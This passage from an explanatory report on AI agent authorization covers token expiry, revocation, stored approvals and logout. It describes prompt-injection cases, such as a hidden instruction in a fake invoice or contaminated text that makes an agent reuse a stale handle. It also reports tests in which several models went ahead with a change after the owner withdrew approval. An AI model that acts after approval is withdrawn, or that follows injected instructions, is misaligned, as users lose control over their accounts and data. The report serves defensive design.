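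None of the controlled studies followed people using an agent on their own accounts for months. A study with sixteen participants can show that an interface confuses people, but not how often a rare and serious mistake would occur. In Li and colleagues' study, a researcher also supervised each session by video, which may have made people more attentive and more complimentary. Simulated tasks could overstate or understate how careful people are, since people might take more care with their own money but less once approving had become routine.

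The evidence favours reviewing routine actions automatically and asking the user a small number of readable questions about the ones that matter. The receipts assistant, for example, could ask for a single confirmation before it submits the claim, showing the five files, the total and the organisation receiving the claim. A user who wouldn't read 30 prompts might still read a list of five files and notice a tax return that doesn't belong there.

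## When should access end within a task?

By the end of call 13, the receipts assistant has downloaded the week's receipts and no longer needs the mailbox. Its mail token still works for the remaining 17 calls, and probably for a while after it submits the claim. This is *lingering authority*, access that stays usable after the reason for granting it has ended. A user who judges the request well can still be exposed to this risk, because an approval that was right when given can become wrong later.

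Few researchers have studied when an agent's access should end within a task. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found that only 72 dealt with authority. The surveyed works included mechanisms for granting and checking permission, but almost none for revoking it when circumstances change or letting it expire.

### Expiry times and finished tasks

Suppose the mail token lasts an hour and the assistant finishes with the mailbox after two minutes. The assistant then has 58 minutes of access it doesn't need. A three-minute token would remove nearly all of that excess, but if the mail server is slow, the token could expire halfway through the downloads. The authorization server has to choose the expiry time when it issues the token, before anyone knows when the assistant will finish. Surapani and colleagues describe both excess access and early expiry. They add that a token expiring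 mid-task forces a new authorisation without reconstructing what the access was for.

Refresh tokens prevent the interruption, but they also let access continue after the task is finished. Watson (2026) points out in the draft standard *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration* that OAuth 2.0 has no binding rules on whether refresh tokens expire. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol also relies on these tokens for long-running work. Tabata (2026) explains in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that, under this version, clients that need extra permissions partway through a task should keep the scopes they requested earlier. An agent's access therefore tends to grow during a task and does not shrink when a step is finished.

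Users should be able to end an agent's access by cancelling the task it was granted for. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis*, give the example of Alice, who asks an assistant on Monday to plan a picnic for Saturday. If she says "Cancel the picnic planning", every permission connected with it should end without disturbing the assistant's other work. But OAuth's standard revocation request withdraws one token at a time, so the assistant's developer would have to keep a record of which tokens belonged to the picnic.

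*Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026), another draft, proposes that the authorization server keep that record. The draft calls an approved task a "mission". The server ties each token to a mission and issues or refreshes tokens only while that mission is active. In the draft's example, a user approves a mission on October 15 to reconcile the third quarter's invoices, and the mission expires on December 31. If the agent finishes in a week, the mission stays active for ten more weeks unless someone revokes it. The basic design marks missions only as active, revoked or expired, though an optional extension adds a completed state. After a mission is revoked, existing access tokens still work until they expire, which takes five minutes in the example, unless the service checks each request with the authorization server.

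### Four ways to end a grant

Time is only one possible limit. Software can also end access after a number of uses, when a step is complete, or when the user's instructions change:

| Access ends | In the receipts run | What it handles badly |
|---|---|---|
| At a set time | The mail token expires after an hour | A task that finishes early or runs late |
| After a number of uses | The assistant may upload five files | A failed upload that uses up one of the five |
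| When a step is complete | Mail access closes once the receipts are saved | A later step that needs the mailbox again |
| When the instructions change | The user says to leave out the hotel bill, and permission to upload it ends | A change that reaches the model but not the enforcement point |

A use limit limits the damage, but an unused permission can stay valid indefinitely, so it also needs an expiry time. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) combines the two in a single-use permission that names one exact change and expires if unused. The service marks the permission as used in the same operation that makes the change, so a second request cannot reuse it. But if the user withdraws the original approval after the software has issued this permission, the permission can still work until it expires.

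Ending access to each resource once its step is done can block some attacks without narrowing any permission. For example, taking over an account through a password reset requires both the browser and the mailbox. If the host closed the mailbox before opening the browser, the assistant could not read the reset email until the following Friday, when the link would normally have expired. But an assistant that found a scan illegible at call 25 would need to regain access to the mailbox to check the original message.

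### When the user changes the instructions

Users who change their mind usually tell the agent, but the model may not act on what they say. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on 18 tasks, each ending in a lasting change to a service. The instructions allowed the change only while the owner's approval, and the conditions under which they gave it, still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The model received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status.

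The table shows how often each model then made the change anyway when no enforcement point blocked it. Figures are based on 36 runs unless stated otherwise. Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because Anthropic's service refused some of the requests.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
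| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

The first column is partly unfair to the models, because they couldn't see many of the changes. But their ordinary tools could have revealed 14 of the 36 changes, and Sonnet still went ahead in 9 of those cases and GPT in 8. A notice that arrived in time almost solved the problem for the three strongest models. In 12 of its 15 failures, Qwen had sent the final request together with the preparation, before any notice could reach it. The status tool helped only models that used it. GPT checked after the change in 34 runs, and Sonnet in 12.

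It is clearly worth telling the model when a user withdraws an approval. But the user should not have to depend on the model taking this into account, so the software that carries out an action needs to check that the approval is still in force when it does so.

### PORTICO: one more file for a timeout repair

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, an enforcement point that ends a coding agent's temporary access when a step is complete. It follows a *task contract*, a file that someone writes before the task begins. The contract lists what the agent can use from the start, what it can request later, which events end that extra access, and what is forbidden throughout.

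In the paper's main example, the agent has to add an optional timeout to code in `src/api.py` and carry it through to `src/serialization.py`. The contract gives the agent the first file, its test file and permission to run that test, and makes the serialization file available on request. It forbids reading a packaging note, changing the project's dependency list, or contacting any network host.

| Step | What happens | PORTICO's response |
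|---|---|---|
| 0 | The task starts | Makes the API file, its test file and the test command available |
| 1 | The agent tries to read the packaging note | Refuses |
| 2 | The agent requests the serialization file | Opens a grant and issues temporary handles |
| 3 | The agent reads and edits the file through the handles | Allows both actions |
| 4 | The tests pass | Closes the grant and removes the handles |
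| 5 | The agent tries an old handle again | Refuses before the action takes effect |

A *handle* is a reference that stands for permission to do one kind of thing to one file. It resembles Hardy's capability, except that PORTICO also ties it to the period when the grant is open. The request in step 2 adds the handles to the options available at the agent's next turn, and the agent must then use one to open the file. After step 4, the model may well remember the file's name, but it can't open the file with the name alone.

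PORTICO launches the tests itself and reads the result, so it does not rely on the model to report that the work is finished. It logs the model's claims to have completed a subgoal as untrusted text, which cannot close or extend a grant. Reopening access requires a new event from a trusted source, such as a person's approval or the start of another phase of work. If the model's claims could extend access, a hidden instruction could keep a file open by making the model say it still needed the file.

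### The rule in symbols

Let V_t be the set of permissions the agent can use at turn *t*, and let α be one temporary permission, including its handle. Let *c* be the first turn after PORTICO processes the event that closes α's grant. The rule is:

α ∉ V_t for every *t* ≥ *c*.

Once a grant has closed, it cannot authorize any later action. PORTICO has to enforce this both by removing the handle from the options given to the model and by rejecting the handle if the model uses it anyway.

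Under this rule, a closed grant no longer justifies using the file. The agent can still use the file if another open grant covers it, and a new grant can create a new permission, α′, for the same file.

The argument that PORTICO obeys the rule goes turn by turn. At the start, V_t contains only what the contract allows. Before deciding each later request, PORTICO processes any closing events, deletes the grants they close, and rebuilds V_t from the starting permissions and the remaining open grants. The closed grant is in neither group, so α cannot return. The argument assumes that PORTICO handles one request at a time, as it did in the tests. A system that handled several at once would need to recheck the handle immediately before each action took effect, because a call it had already allowed could otherwise finish after the grant closed.

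### The same system without revocation

To isolate the effect of closing grants, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that had the same starting permissions and opened the same grants at the same turns, but never closed them. The main model was Qwen3-Coder 30B. In ten runs, both versions completed every task and made the same decisions until PORTICO closed the grant. PORTICO then rejected all ten attempts to reread a file through that grant, while the other version permitted all ten.

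In six further cases, a script obtained permission to change a file, used it once, and tried to use it again after that permission should have ended. PORTICO carried out none of the six forbidden writes, while the version that did not revoke permissions carried out all six.

These clean splits follow almost directly from the design, since a system that never closes a grant can't reject an action because its grant has closed. Santos-Grueiro describes the write test as a check that the software follows its own rules. The results show that the mechanism works in these cases, but not how often an agent would misuse lingering access.

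In a third test, the model used a handle properly, then received contaminated text telling it to use the handle again. In the non-revoking version, all six of these later actions went ahead: two file writes, two changes to version-control data and two connections to dummy network hosts. PORTICO blocked all six. So a model can misuse leftover access when hostile text prompts it to, though the danger may rarely appear in routine work. Every system tested, including one with full access, finished all 14 tasks drawn from eight real Python projects without a forbidden action.

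### Showing the model more options

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether a longer list of options leads an agent to attempt more forbidden actions. One version of the system enforced the same rules as PORTICO but showed the model a much broader range of actions, including many that the system would refuse to carry out. Over 20 runs of four tasks, neither version executed a forbidden action. PORTICO blocked 67 attempts and the broader version blocked 84.

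These tests don't settle how hiding what the agent cannot use affects the model's behaviour. The first result seemed to favour hiding it, but the result reversed in a second check on eight other tasks, where PORTICO blocked 48 attempts and the broader version blocked 39. The safety result was the same for both versions because both checked every action before executing it.

The original 20 runs also show that strict rules can prevent many tasks from being completed. PORTICO and the broader version each completed only five. A looser filter completed all 20 but let through ten forbidden actions. Revocation did not cause the failures, because the non-revoking version also completed five.

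### What the results depend on

The samples are small, and many of the runs repeat the same task with the same model. Santos-Grueiro treats these repeats as checks on reproducibility, not as independent evidence. A supplementary test ran GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 on only three tasks each.

PORTICO also depends on a good contract. In the larger tests, the same contract determined what PORTICO blocked and what the scorer counted as a violation, so a score of zero violations shows only that PORTICO followed the contract. The tests of reuse after closure used separate scoring files. Santos-Grueiro altered the timeout contract to test the effect of mistakes. Leaving out the serialization file blocked legitimate work, including it from the start meant there was no temporary grant to close, and listing the wrong note as available gave the agent a file it should never have seen.

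Eight templates covered all 70 of the study's task contracts, which suggests that nobody would need to write each one from scratch. The study did not measure how long a contract takes to write or whether two people would write the same one. Programming is also a favourable case because a passing test is a clear signal that software can observe. For the receipts assistant, the nearest equivalent is a confirmation number from the expense site. A request such as "keep my inbox tidy" has no obvious finishing point.

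Closing access too early can prevent an agent from finishing its task. In further runs on real projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 combinations of task and model, while a version that kept its grants for the whole task completed all 42. Some contracts closed a grant too soon or provided no way to reopen it, and some models never requested a new one. Users can notice an unfinished task more easily than leftover access.

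The guarantee covers only calls that pass through PORTICO. If the agent had an ordinary command line that PORTICO did not control, it could open the serialization file by name after the grant closed. Santos-Grueiro has not tested browser tools or connections to online services, which are most of what the receipts assistant uses. With online services, a token may also have already produced other credentials or started a job. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) warns that revoking the original token may leave those untouched.

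Closing access also does not remove what the model has already read. Blocking the agent from a file stops it from seeing later versions or making further edits, but achieves little else if the full text is still in the conversation. This limit is serious for the receipts assistant, because closing the mailbox after call 13 leaves all seven messages in the model's working text, including the two that were not receipts and any instruction hidden in them. The agent could still send that text elsewhere through the browser. Starting the form-filling step in a fresh conversation, with only the five files and the claim details, would remove most of this risk.

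### Renewing access without asking again

Short grants need frequent renewal, and if a person has to approve each renewal, approval fatigue can cancel the benefit. Surapani and colleagues warn that excessive requests also push people towards broad "remember my approval" grants. Even if the receipts assistant asked for approval only three times every Friday, its user would answer 156 prompts a year.

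PORTICO avoids most of this because the contract specifies in advance which requests to grant. In the timeout example, nobody clicks anything when the agent asks for the serialization file or when the grant closes. A standing approval can work in a similar way. Santos-Grueiro's *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* allows an "Allow Always" rule as long as the software uses the rule's recorded scope to derive a separate permission for each exact action. The receipts assistant's user could then approve uploads from the Receipts folder once, and the host could issue a new single-use permission for each file. This limits reuse, but the original scope still has to be sensible, because the host will keep issuing permissions for anything inside it.

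Some renewals do need a person's approval, such as when the user's instructions have changed or the agent requests access outside the original scope. The prompt must then explain what the access is for. Suppose Alice asks her assistant on Monday to arrange a picnic, and on Tuesday afternoon it asks for permission to book a park. The standard consent screen doesn't mention the picnic, so she might reasonably mistake the request for a phishing attack, as Chen and colleagues point out.

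## What happens to old permissions when a later session has new instructions?

PORTICO closes a grant when a step is complete, but most agent products keep some permissions after the whole task ends so the user doesn't have to grant them again. A session is one continuous run with its own conversation and instructions, and the next one may have a different purpose. Suppose the receipts assistant's user opens a new session in November and asks it to find a cheap flight home for Christmas. The user doesn't want it to file an expense claim that day, but it can probably still read the mailbox, upload files from Documents and submit claims.

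*Always-On Agents* explains why stored permissions complicate safety checks. If an agent resets after every task, its designer only has to check whether the current instructions are clean and the current tool calls are authorised. Once a stored record can authorise an action, the designer also has to check where the record came from and whether it still applies.

### How earlier access reaches a later session

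Old access can arrive through stored approval rules, through account connections that stay live, and through reopened conversations or saved memory. Each time, the software keeps the permission and drops some of the circumstances in which the user gave it:

| Route | What the user agreed to | What the software kept | What it dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rule | Uploads, while filing one Friday's receipts | A rule that allows the upload tool | The files and the website involved |
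| Account connection | Reading mail to find receipts | A refresh token for the whole mailbox | The purpose |
| Reopened conversation | Access to a folder for one piece of work | The conversation and its folder permission | The fact that the work was finished |
| Saved memory | "Don't check with me on claims under $500 this week" | A note that the user doesn't want questions about claims under $500 | "This week" |

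The account connection is the easiest to forget, because a new session gets it without further approval. The user approved it once on the mail provider's consent page, and the host can obtain a new access token whenever any session needs one. An assistant looking for flights might sensibly search the mailbox for a frequent-flyer number, and would then read whatever else matched the search. Connections can also carry over from one product to another. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can fetch connectors from a user's account on Claude's website, so a service connected for chat may also be available to a coding agent.

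### When an approval records only a name

Programmers often let a coding agent run `npm test`, which runs a project's tests. Claude Code's prompt for this command offers to stop asking about any command that begins with `npm test`. But the command that `npm test` actually runs is stored in one of the project's files. If a colleague, an update or the agent itself edits that command, the next `npm test` runs something different and the stored rule still matches. This is the time-of-check to time-of-use flaw again, with weeks instead of seconds between the check and the use.

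Skills and connected tools have the same weakness. The receipts assistant's user might approve a skill called "file-receipts" in June, and the provider might update it in September to send every scan to an outside text-recognition service. Comparing lists of tools wouldn't reliably reveal this. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) points out that a tool that looks unchanged can start calling different software on a remote server, and that a new version may do exactly what the old one did.

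A host could store a fingerprint of the approved content and ask for approval again whenever the fingerprint changed. That would catch an edited test script, but Zhang and Zhang warn that tying an approval to an exact state also rejects many harmless changes. Programmers on projects whose tests change daily would have to answer the same prompt each day.

Approvals that wait for an answer are easier to protect. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the complete call when it asks for approval, including the tool's name, its arguments and the records they refer to. If the approver says yes three hours later, the system runs the saved call, so the model cannot change the amount or recipient in the meantime. But the saved call refers to the tool by name, so it would not reveal a change in the tool's code.

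### How four agents store approvals

Four current agents differ in how closely a later action must match the approved one and in how long an approval lasts. They are Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI (Google's command-line agent) and goose (an open-source agent).

| Agent | What a later action must match | How long the approval lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, shell commands | The text of the command, exactly or with wildcards | Indefinitely, within one code repository |
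| Claude Code, file edits | Editing files | Until the session ends |
| Codex | The first words of the command, in the same order | Future runs, in any of the user's projects |
| Gemini CLI | The tool's name and, optionally, a pattern in its arguments | All future sessions, in the same mode or a more permissive one |
| goose | The tool's name | Until the user changes the setting |

The saved rules have no field for the task or an expiry date. Claude Code comes closest to offering temporary approval, but only for file edits, as Anthropic's summary of its approval types shows. A shell command approved during a ten-minute repair can still be approved a year later.

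Of the four, Claude Code matches commands to saved rules most carefully. A rule for `find` doesn't cover a `find` command that deletes files, which a simple prefix rule would allow. If the user approves a line that chains several commands together, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five. It offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow. A rule that forbids all shell commands in Claude Code also blocks them in Cowork, but a rule that allows them doesn't carry over.

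According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex saves an approved command in the user's own settings, so the approval carries over to other projects. These rules let a command run outside the sandbox, the isolated environment Codex normally uses. OpenAI gives the example of `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed code change on GitHub. A rule for that prefix matches any command that begins with those three words, so it covers any change in any repository the user can see, but it misses the same request if an option comes before `view`. Codex may suggest the prefix, and OpenAI tells users to check the suggestion carefully. Codex ignores rules that come with a project, such as code downloaded from a stranger, unless the user has marked the project as trusted.

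Gemini CLI shows the option to allow a tool in all future sessions only if the user turns that option on, according to Google's *Gemini CLI configuration*. Its saved approvals depend on the mode in which the user gave them. The four modes range from "plan", which is read-only, to "yolo", which approves everything. Google's *Policy engine* states that an approval given in one mode also applies in every more permissive mode, so one given in "plan" applies in all four. Google reasons that someone who trusts a tool in the strictest mode has chosen to trust it in general. That is doubtful, since a user might approve a tool in "plan" because little can go wrong there, and the approval would still apply when the agent can change files.

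The settings in goose are the simplest and the broadest. Users can set each tool to "Always Allow", "Ask Before" or "Never Allow", and *Managing Tool Permissions* advises them to review these settings as their tasks change. One of its examples, for writing documentation, always allows edits to Markdown text and never allows edits to code. But the guide describes a single text editor tool, and a setting for that whole tool could not allow one kind of edit while blocking the other. Reading rarely triggers a permission request, because goose asks only about tools it classes as "write" tools.

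### Reopened conversations

Michael and Roesner found that a new Claude Cowork session started without the folder permissions from earlier ones. But the earlier sessions stayed in the app's history, and a reopened one could still use its permission to read or delete files in the folder. A warning in Cowork's permission prompt had implied that starting a new task would remove the permission.

These tests date from late May and early June 2026. A later version of the paper, which cites news reports from September, keeps the finding but doesn't report retesting Cowork, so the current app may behave differently. A user can check by reopening an old session and asking it to open a harmless file in the folder.

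Reopening a conversation restores its old text along with the permission. Suppose the receipts assistant read the stranger's fake invoice in August and ignored the hidden instruction. In November the user reopens that conversation to ask about a missing refund. The hidden instruction is back in the model's working text, the assistant again has access to the folder that holds the tax return, and a newer or weaker model might obey the instruction this time. Deleting old conversations limits this risk, and Gemini CLI does so after 30 days by default.

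Saved sessions can also lose permissions that the user did give. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) checked whether agents act after an approval and stop after a refusal. Seven of 300 paired approvals led to unfinished work. Restoring a run in CrewAI, a toolkit for building agents, lost work that a person had approved. More seriously, four public workflows built with the automation tool n8n carried out protected actions after a person clicked "Reject". The paper recommends that software keep the latest approval or refusal, with its conditions, until there is evidence that the system has complied.

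### Memories that read like permissions

According to Anthropic, Claude Code loads a project's settings, skills and automatically saved memory from the same folder. A new session in that project can therefore start with both old permissions and old notes.

A note in memory is not a grant, and an enforcement point that follows fixed rules will ignore it. The model will read it, however, and so might an automatic reviewer. Anthropic's reviewer has often made mistakes by treating something the user said as consent, and a remark that has lost its context is especially easy to misread. *Always-On Agents* proposes six questions to ask about any stored item. For the note about claims under $500, the answers expose the problem quickly:

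| Property | Question | The $500 note |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | What lets it influence an action? | A remark in a conversation |
| Scope | Which users, tasks and times does it apply to? | One user's claims, for one week |
| Mutability | Can it change or lapse? | It should have lapsed after a week |
| Provenance | Where did it come from, and when? | The user, in March |
| Recoverability | Can someone undo it and its effects? | Deleting it won't withdraw claims already filed |
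| Actionability | Is it evidence, a preference or a command? | A preference |

The assistant saved one sentence, which contained none of these answers. Gemini CLI has an experimental memory feature, off by default, that shows the user each proposed change and applies it only if the user approves. This gives the user one more thing to approve, but a person who read the $500 note the same day would probably notice that "this week" was missing.

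### Scheduled runs with nobody watching

The receipts assistant runs every Friday whether or not its user is at the computer. If it needs an approval at 5 p.m. and the user has gone home, somebody must already have decided what happens. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which catalogues the design decisions in the software around a model, compares four defaults for a run that nobody is watching:

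| What the run may do | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | No set-up | A hostile web page can use the whole computer and the network |
| Edit the project and run read-only commands | Safe | Each scheduled job needs its own rules for anything else |
| Anything except flagged commands | Fewer refusals | A hostile page can still send files away |
| Work in a sandbox that reaches only listed websites | Strong protection | Someone has to write the list |

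The last option suits the receipts assistant because its list would need only the mail provider and the expense site. The list would stop the assistant from uploading the tax return to a stranger's web address, but not from attaching it to the claim.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* argues that a run nobody is watching should refuse anything that requires a person, rather than act on that person's authority. Software can fail to do this if it treats a whole conversation as watched because the user sent one message, even when a timer starts later turns hours afterward. It can also let a scheduled prompt run the command that adds an approval rule, or let an agent schedule a second run with looser permissions than its own.

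Some products already refuse by default. When no user is present, Gemini CLI treats "ask the user" as a denial. According to Anthropic, Claude Code has a mode that never prompts and denies calls that would otherwise need a person's approval.

Refusals are safe only if someone finds out about them, because an assistant that silently skipped a receipt every Friday would cost its user money for months. *Agentao* (2026) describes a system for unattended jobs, such as a nightly project summary, in which a run fails visibly if it meets a denied operation, exceeds its step limit or ends without the required result line. *KAPPA* (2026), a system that checks proofs in statistics papers, works in short unattended sessions under a fixed permission file. The file allows only the system's own scripts, so network access and changes to the rules are refused. After each session, a program counts the refusals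 and stops the job if they include commands that should have run.

A fixed permission file works well for a job that lasts a few days, but the receipts assistant might run for years. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates long-term permission from the authority to act today. The user signs a standing delegation that names the agent, its widest permitted scope, its schedule and a fixed end date. At each scheduled run, the system uses this delegation to issue a short-lived permission for that run alone. The paper's reason is that an organisation's policies may have changed since the last run and no person is there to notice. Issuing a new permission each week lets software check instead. If the user were no longer on the employer's staff list, the system could decline to issue Friday's permission, and the assistant would stop filing claims with a former employer.

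### When the agent changes after the approval

The agent may change even if the user's instructions don't. Its provider might switch it to a new model, the user might install a skill, or the agent might save a rule it worked out itself. The start field in the grant record can reveal such changes, but it doesn't determine which of them should end the grant. Asking the user to renew the grant after every update would be tiresome, but if the user were never asked, an agent they had never assessed would inherit all the old permissions.

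Zhang and Zhang propose settling this in advance by giving each grant two separate limits. A *transition envelope* lists the kinds of change to the agent that leave the grant valid. An *effect ceiling* is the largest set of effects the grant can ever allow. If the agent changes in a way the envelope doesn't list, the grant is suspended before the next protected action, even if that action is small and within the ceiling.

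They sort the relevant changes into six overlapping classes. The examples here apply them to the receipts assistant:

| What changes | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the agent | A new model, skill or saved instruction | Assess the agent again, and continue only if the envelope allows this kind of change |
| Capability | A text-recognition tool with network access | Work out what the agent can now affect, then narrow its access or ask |
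| Delegation | A new scan reader | Give it only what its part of the task needs |
| Phase of the task | Moving from drafting a claim to submitting it | Require an explicit step first |
| Trust | Text from an email enters memory | Track where it came from, and review before serious actions |
| Enforcement | Someone loosens the approval settings | Block until a person outside the agent's control approves |

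A monitor is most likely to miss a change in the phase of the task. When the assistant moves from drafting to submitting, its model, tools and memory can all stay the same, but its next action has much greater consequences.

Below the ceiling, the agent's access can move up and down. Let B be the ceiling and P_t the set of effects available at time *t*. If the software proposes some new set of permissions, the monitor, an enforcement point that the agent cannot modify, keeps only the part inside the ceiling:

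P_t = (proposed permissions) ∩ B.

Access can be reduced without justification, but expanding it requires evidence of a kind specified in the grant. For example, B might include reading mail, saving receipts, filling in the claim form and submitting it, with only the first three available at the start. The grant could make submission available after the user has checked four claims and found them correct. Further correct claims would not give the assistant access to the user's bank, because that is outside B and only a new grant can change B.

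Many companies' guidelines give agents more freedom when they perform well. Zhang and Zhang accept this up to a fixed limit, but object to letting good performance raise the limit itself. The test results and error rates used as evidence often come from the same session that would gain the extra freedom, and an agent that is good at its job may be no better at resisting a hidden instruction.

They also prove that changes to the agent cannot take its effects beyond what users granted. For an action *a*, let Req(*a*) be the effects that the monitor has verified as requested, and Eff(*a*) the effects that actually occur. Then

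Eff(*a*) ⊆ Req(*a*) ⊆ P_t ⊆ B.

The monitor enforces the second link by rejecting any request outside P_t, and the third follows from the formula above. The first link is an assumption, and it is the hardest to satisfy. If the monitor has only the name `npm test`, it cannot determine what the command will do, and the guarantee fails. The proof also requires every protected effect to pass through the monitor, and every sub-agent to stay within a ceiling that a user set.

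Even when all this holds, the theorem doesn't show that an action serves the user, or that data won't flow between two permitted effects. If B included reading Documents and uploading to the expense site, an agent could upload the tax return there and stay within B. Setting B is also difficult, because a lower ceiling protects more but interrupts more useful work. Zhang and Zhang have not measured how often real agents drift from what users approved, or how often the envelope would suspend a grant over a harmless update. For now, the idea is most useful as a set of questions to answer before making an approval permanent.

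### Reusing approvals or asking afresh

Reusing an approval saves the user from answering the same question again, which reduces approval fatigue. But it also removes a chance to stop an attack. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that stored approvals can substantially raise the success rate of injected instructions.

Surapani and colleagues argue that a system should decide on each action separately, taking the session into account, instead of relying on broad trust at the start. Software can check each of the receipts assistant's 30 calls against a stored rule, the current task and the current set-up, and ask the user only about the unclear or serious ones.

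Several organisations already divide actions in roughly this way. OpenAI's *running codex safely* describes how the company configures Codex for its own engineers. Stored rules allow common, harmless commands, such as viewing proposed code changes, while other rules block dangerous commands or require approval. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex also always asks before using a connected tool labelled "destructive", even if the user's settings would otherwise allow it. This check depends on the tool's provider applying the label, so it helps more against accidents than against a malicious tool.

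*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for running scientific workflows with coding agents, adjusted its permission rules after trying them out. By default, an agent can edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking. It must ask before submitting a workflow or writing anywhere else in the user's home folder, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands. The home folder contains the agent's own settings, so an agent that could write there without asking could change its own permissions. An "autopilot" level removes all of these confirmations.

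Under the same division, the receipts assistant would reuse its approvals for finding and saving receipts but ask again before each submission. It would ask 52 questions a year, compared with 1,560 if it asked about every call. The Christmas flight search would be a new task, so it would start with neither approval.

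## What ends when a user logs out or withdraws access?

Suppose the receipts assistant's user gets a company card in December and signs out of the assistant's app because they have no more expenses to claim. The assistant may still be able to read their mail the following Friday, even though they assume that signing out ended its access.

People tend to think of access as one thing, but the assistant's user has five to deal with:

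- A *login session* is a service's record that someone has logged in on a particular browser or app. It is separate from the agent's own session. The user may have login sessions with the assistant's app, the mail provider and the expense site.
- The *account connection* is the mail provider's record that the user let the assistant read the mailbox.
- The *tokens* are the credentials that the assistant's host obtained through that connection.
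- The *folder permission* is a setting on the user's computer, in the operating system or the host.
- *Copies of data* remain in the assistant's conversations and memory, and possibly in its provider's logs.

### Signing out

Many apps let people log in with an account they already have elsewhere, often through OpenID Connect, a login system built on OAuth. A user who logs in to the assistant with their mail account has one session with the assistant and another with the mail provider. Logging out of the assistant may leave the mail session open. *OpenID Connect RP-Initiated Logout 1.0* (Jones, de Medeiros and colleagues, 2022) defines how an app can send the user's browser to the account provider, which should ask whether to log out there too. Jones and colleagues warn that someone using a public kiosk may expect to be completely logged out.

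If the user agrees, the provider also notifies the other apps they logged in to with that account. Some of these notices travel through the browser and reach an app only if its page is still active there. *OpenID Connect Back-Channel Logout 1.0 incorporating errata set 1* (Jones and Bradley, 2023) defines a more reliable method, in which the provider contacts the app's server directly. But a provider on the public internet cannot reach an app behind a firewall or a typical home router, so this method would not suit an assistant whose host runs on the user's laptop.

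Even if the notice arrives, the assistant may keep its access to the mailbox. An app that needs to work while its user is away can request the `offline_access` permission and receive a refresh token for that purpose. According to Jones and Bradley, logging out normally should not revoke these refresh tokens, though it should revoke the session's others. The receipts assistant runs unattended, so its refresh token is probably one that logging out should not revoke.

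It makes sense for an agent's access to continue after the user logs out, since someone who logs out of their mail on a library computer doesn't expect the agent to stop filing their Friday expense claims. But this makes logging out a poor way to withdraw the agent's access.

Login providers also treat logout and token revocation separately. Auth0, a company that supplies login systems, explains in its support page *Refresh Token with Token Flow (/oauth/token) Still Works after Back-Channel Logout* that refresh tokens remain usable after logout has ended the login session. Revoking a refresh token likewise doesn't end the login session, according to Auth0's *Revoking Refresh Token does Not Trigger Backchannel Session Logout*. Keycloak, an open-source login system, lets users view and revoke offline tokens on their account page, according to the documentation quoted in the forum thread *Revoke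 offline token on logout*.

### Disconnecting the account

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard request that an app can use to give up its own access. The app sends its token to the authorization server, which checks that the token belongs to that app and then invalidates it. An app can do this when its user logs out or uninstalls it, so that the user isn't left with a working connection they have forgotten, but the standard doesn't require it.

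The user can also withdraw the grant directly, usually on the mail provider's account page. This is safer because it works even if the assistant's developer didn't build the revocation request into the app.

The effect of revocation also depends on which token the app revokes. The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens. When an app revokes a refresh token, a server that supports both should also invalidate every access token from the same grant. If the app revokes only an access token, the server may leave the refresh token valid, and the app can use it to get another access token.

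How quickly access ends depends on the type of access token. Some tokens are references that the mail server must look up with the authorization server at every request, so a revocation can take effect almost immediately. Others are self-contained, and the mail server accepts them without that lookup. If the assistant gets a self-contained token at 5:00 p.m. that lasts an hour, and the user disconnects the assistant at 5:05, it can't renew the token but may be able to read mail until 6:00. Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest short-lived access tokens as one way to limit this delay.

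### What each action ends

The table applies these rules to the receipts assistant. "Varies" means that the result depends on the app, the provider or their settings.

| User action | Login sessions | Mail connection | Tokens | Folder permission | Copies of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the app | Usually stay | Stays | Stay until they expire | Varies | Stay |
| Signing out of the assistant | Assistant's ends, mail provider's varies | Varies | Varies | Varies | Usually stay |
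| Signing out of the mail provider | Provider's ends, others vary | Usually stays | Offline refresh token normally stays | Stays | Stay |
| Changing the mail password | Varies | Varies | Varies | Stays | Stay |
| Disconnecting the assistant at the mail provider | Usually stay | Ends | Refresh token ends, access token may last until it expires | Stays | Stay |
| Uninstalling the assistant | Browser logins stay | Varies | Varies | Varies | Provider's copies usually stay |

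Of these actions, only disconnecting the assistant at the mail provider reliably ends the mail connection, and it doesn't affect the expense site. The assistant uses that site through the browser's cookie, so the user has to log out of the site in the same browser. Deleting the cookie would stop that browser from using the login, but might not end the session on the site's server.

When Michael and Roesner tested Claude Cowork in mid-2026, they found no way to revoke a folder permission within the app. As far as they could tell, a user had to uninstall Cowork or use the operating system's controls, if there were any.

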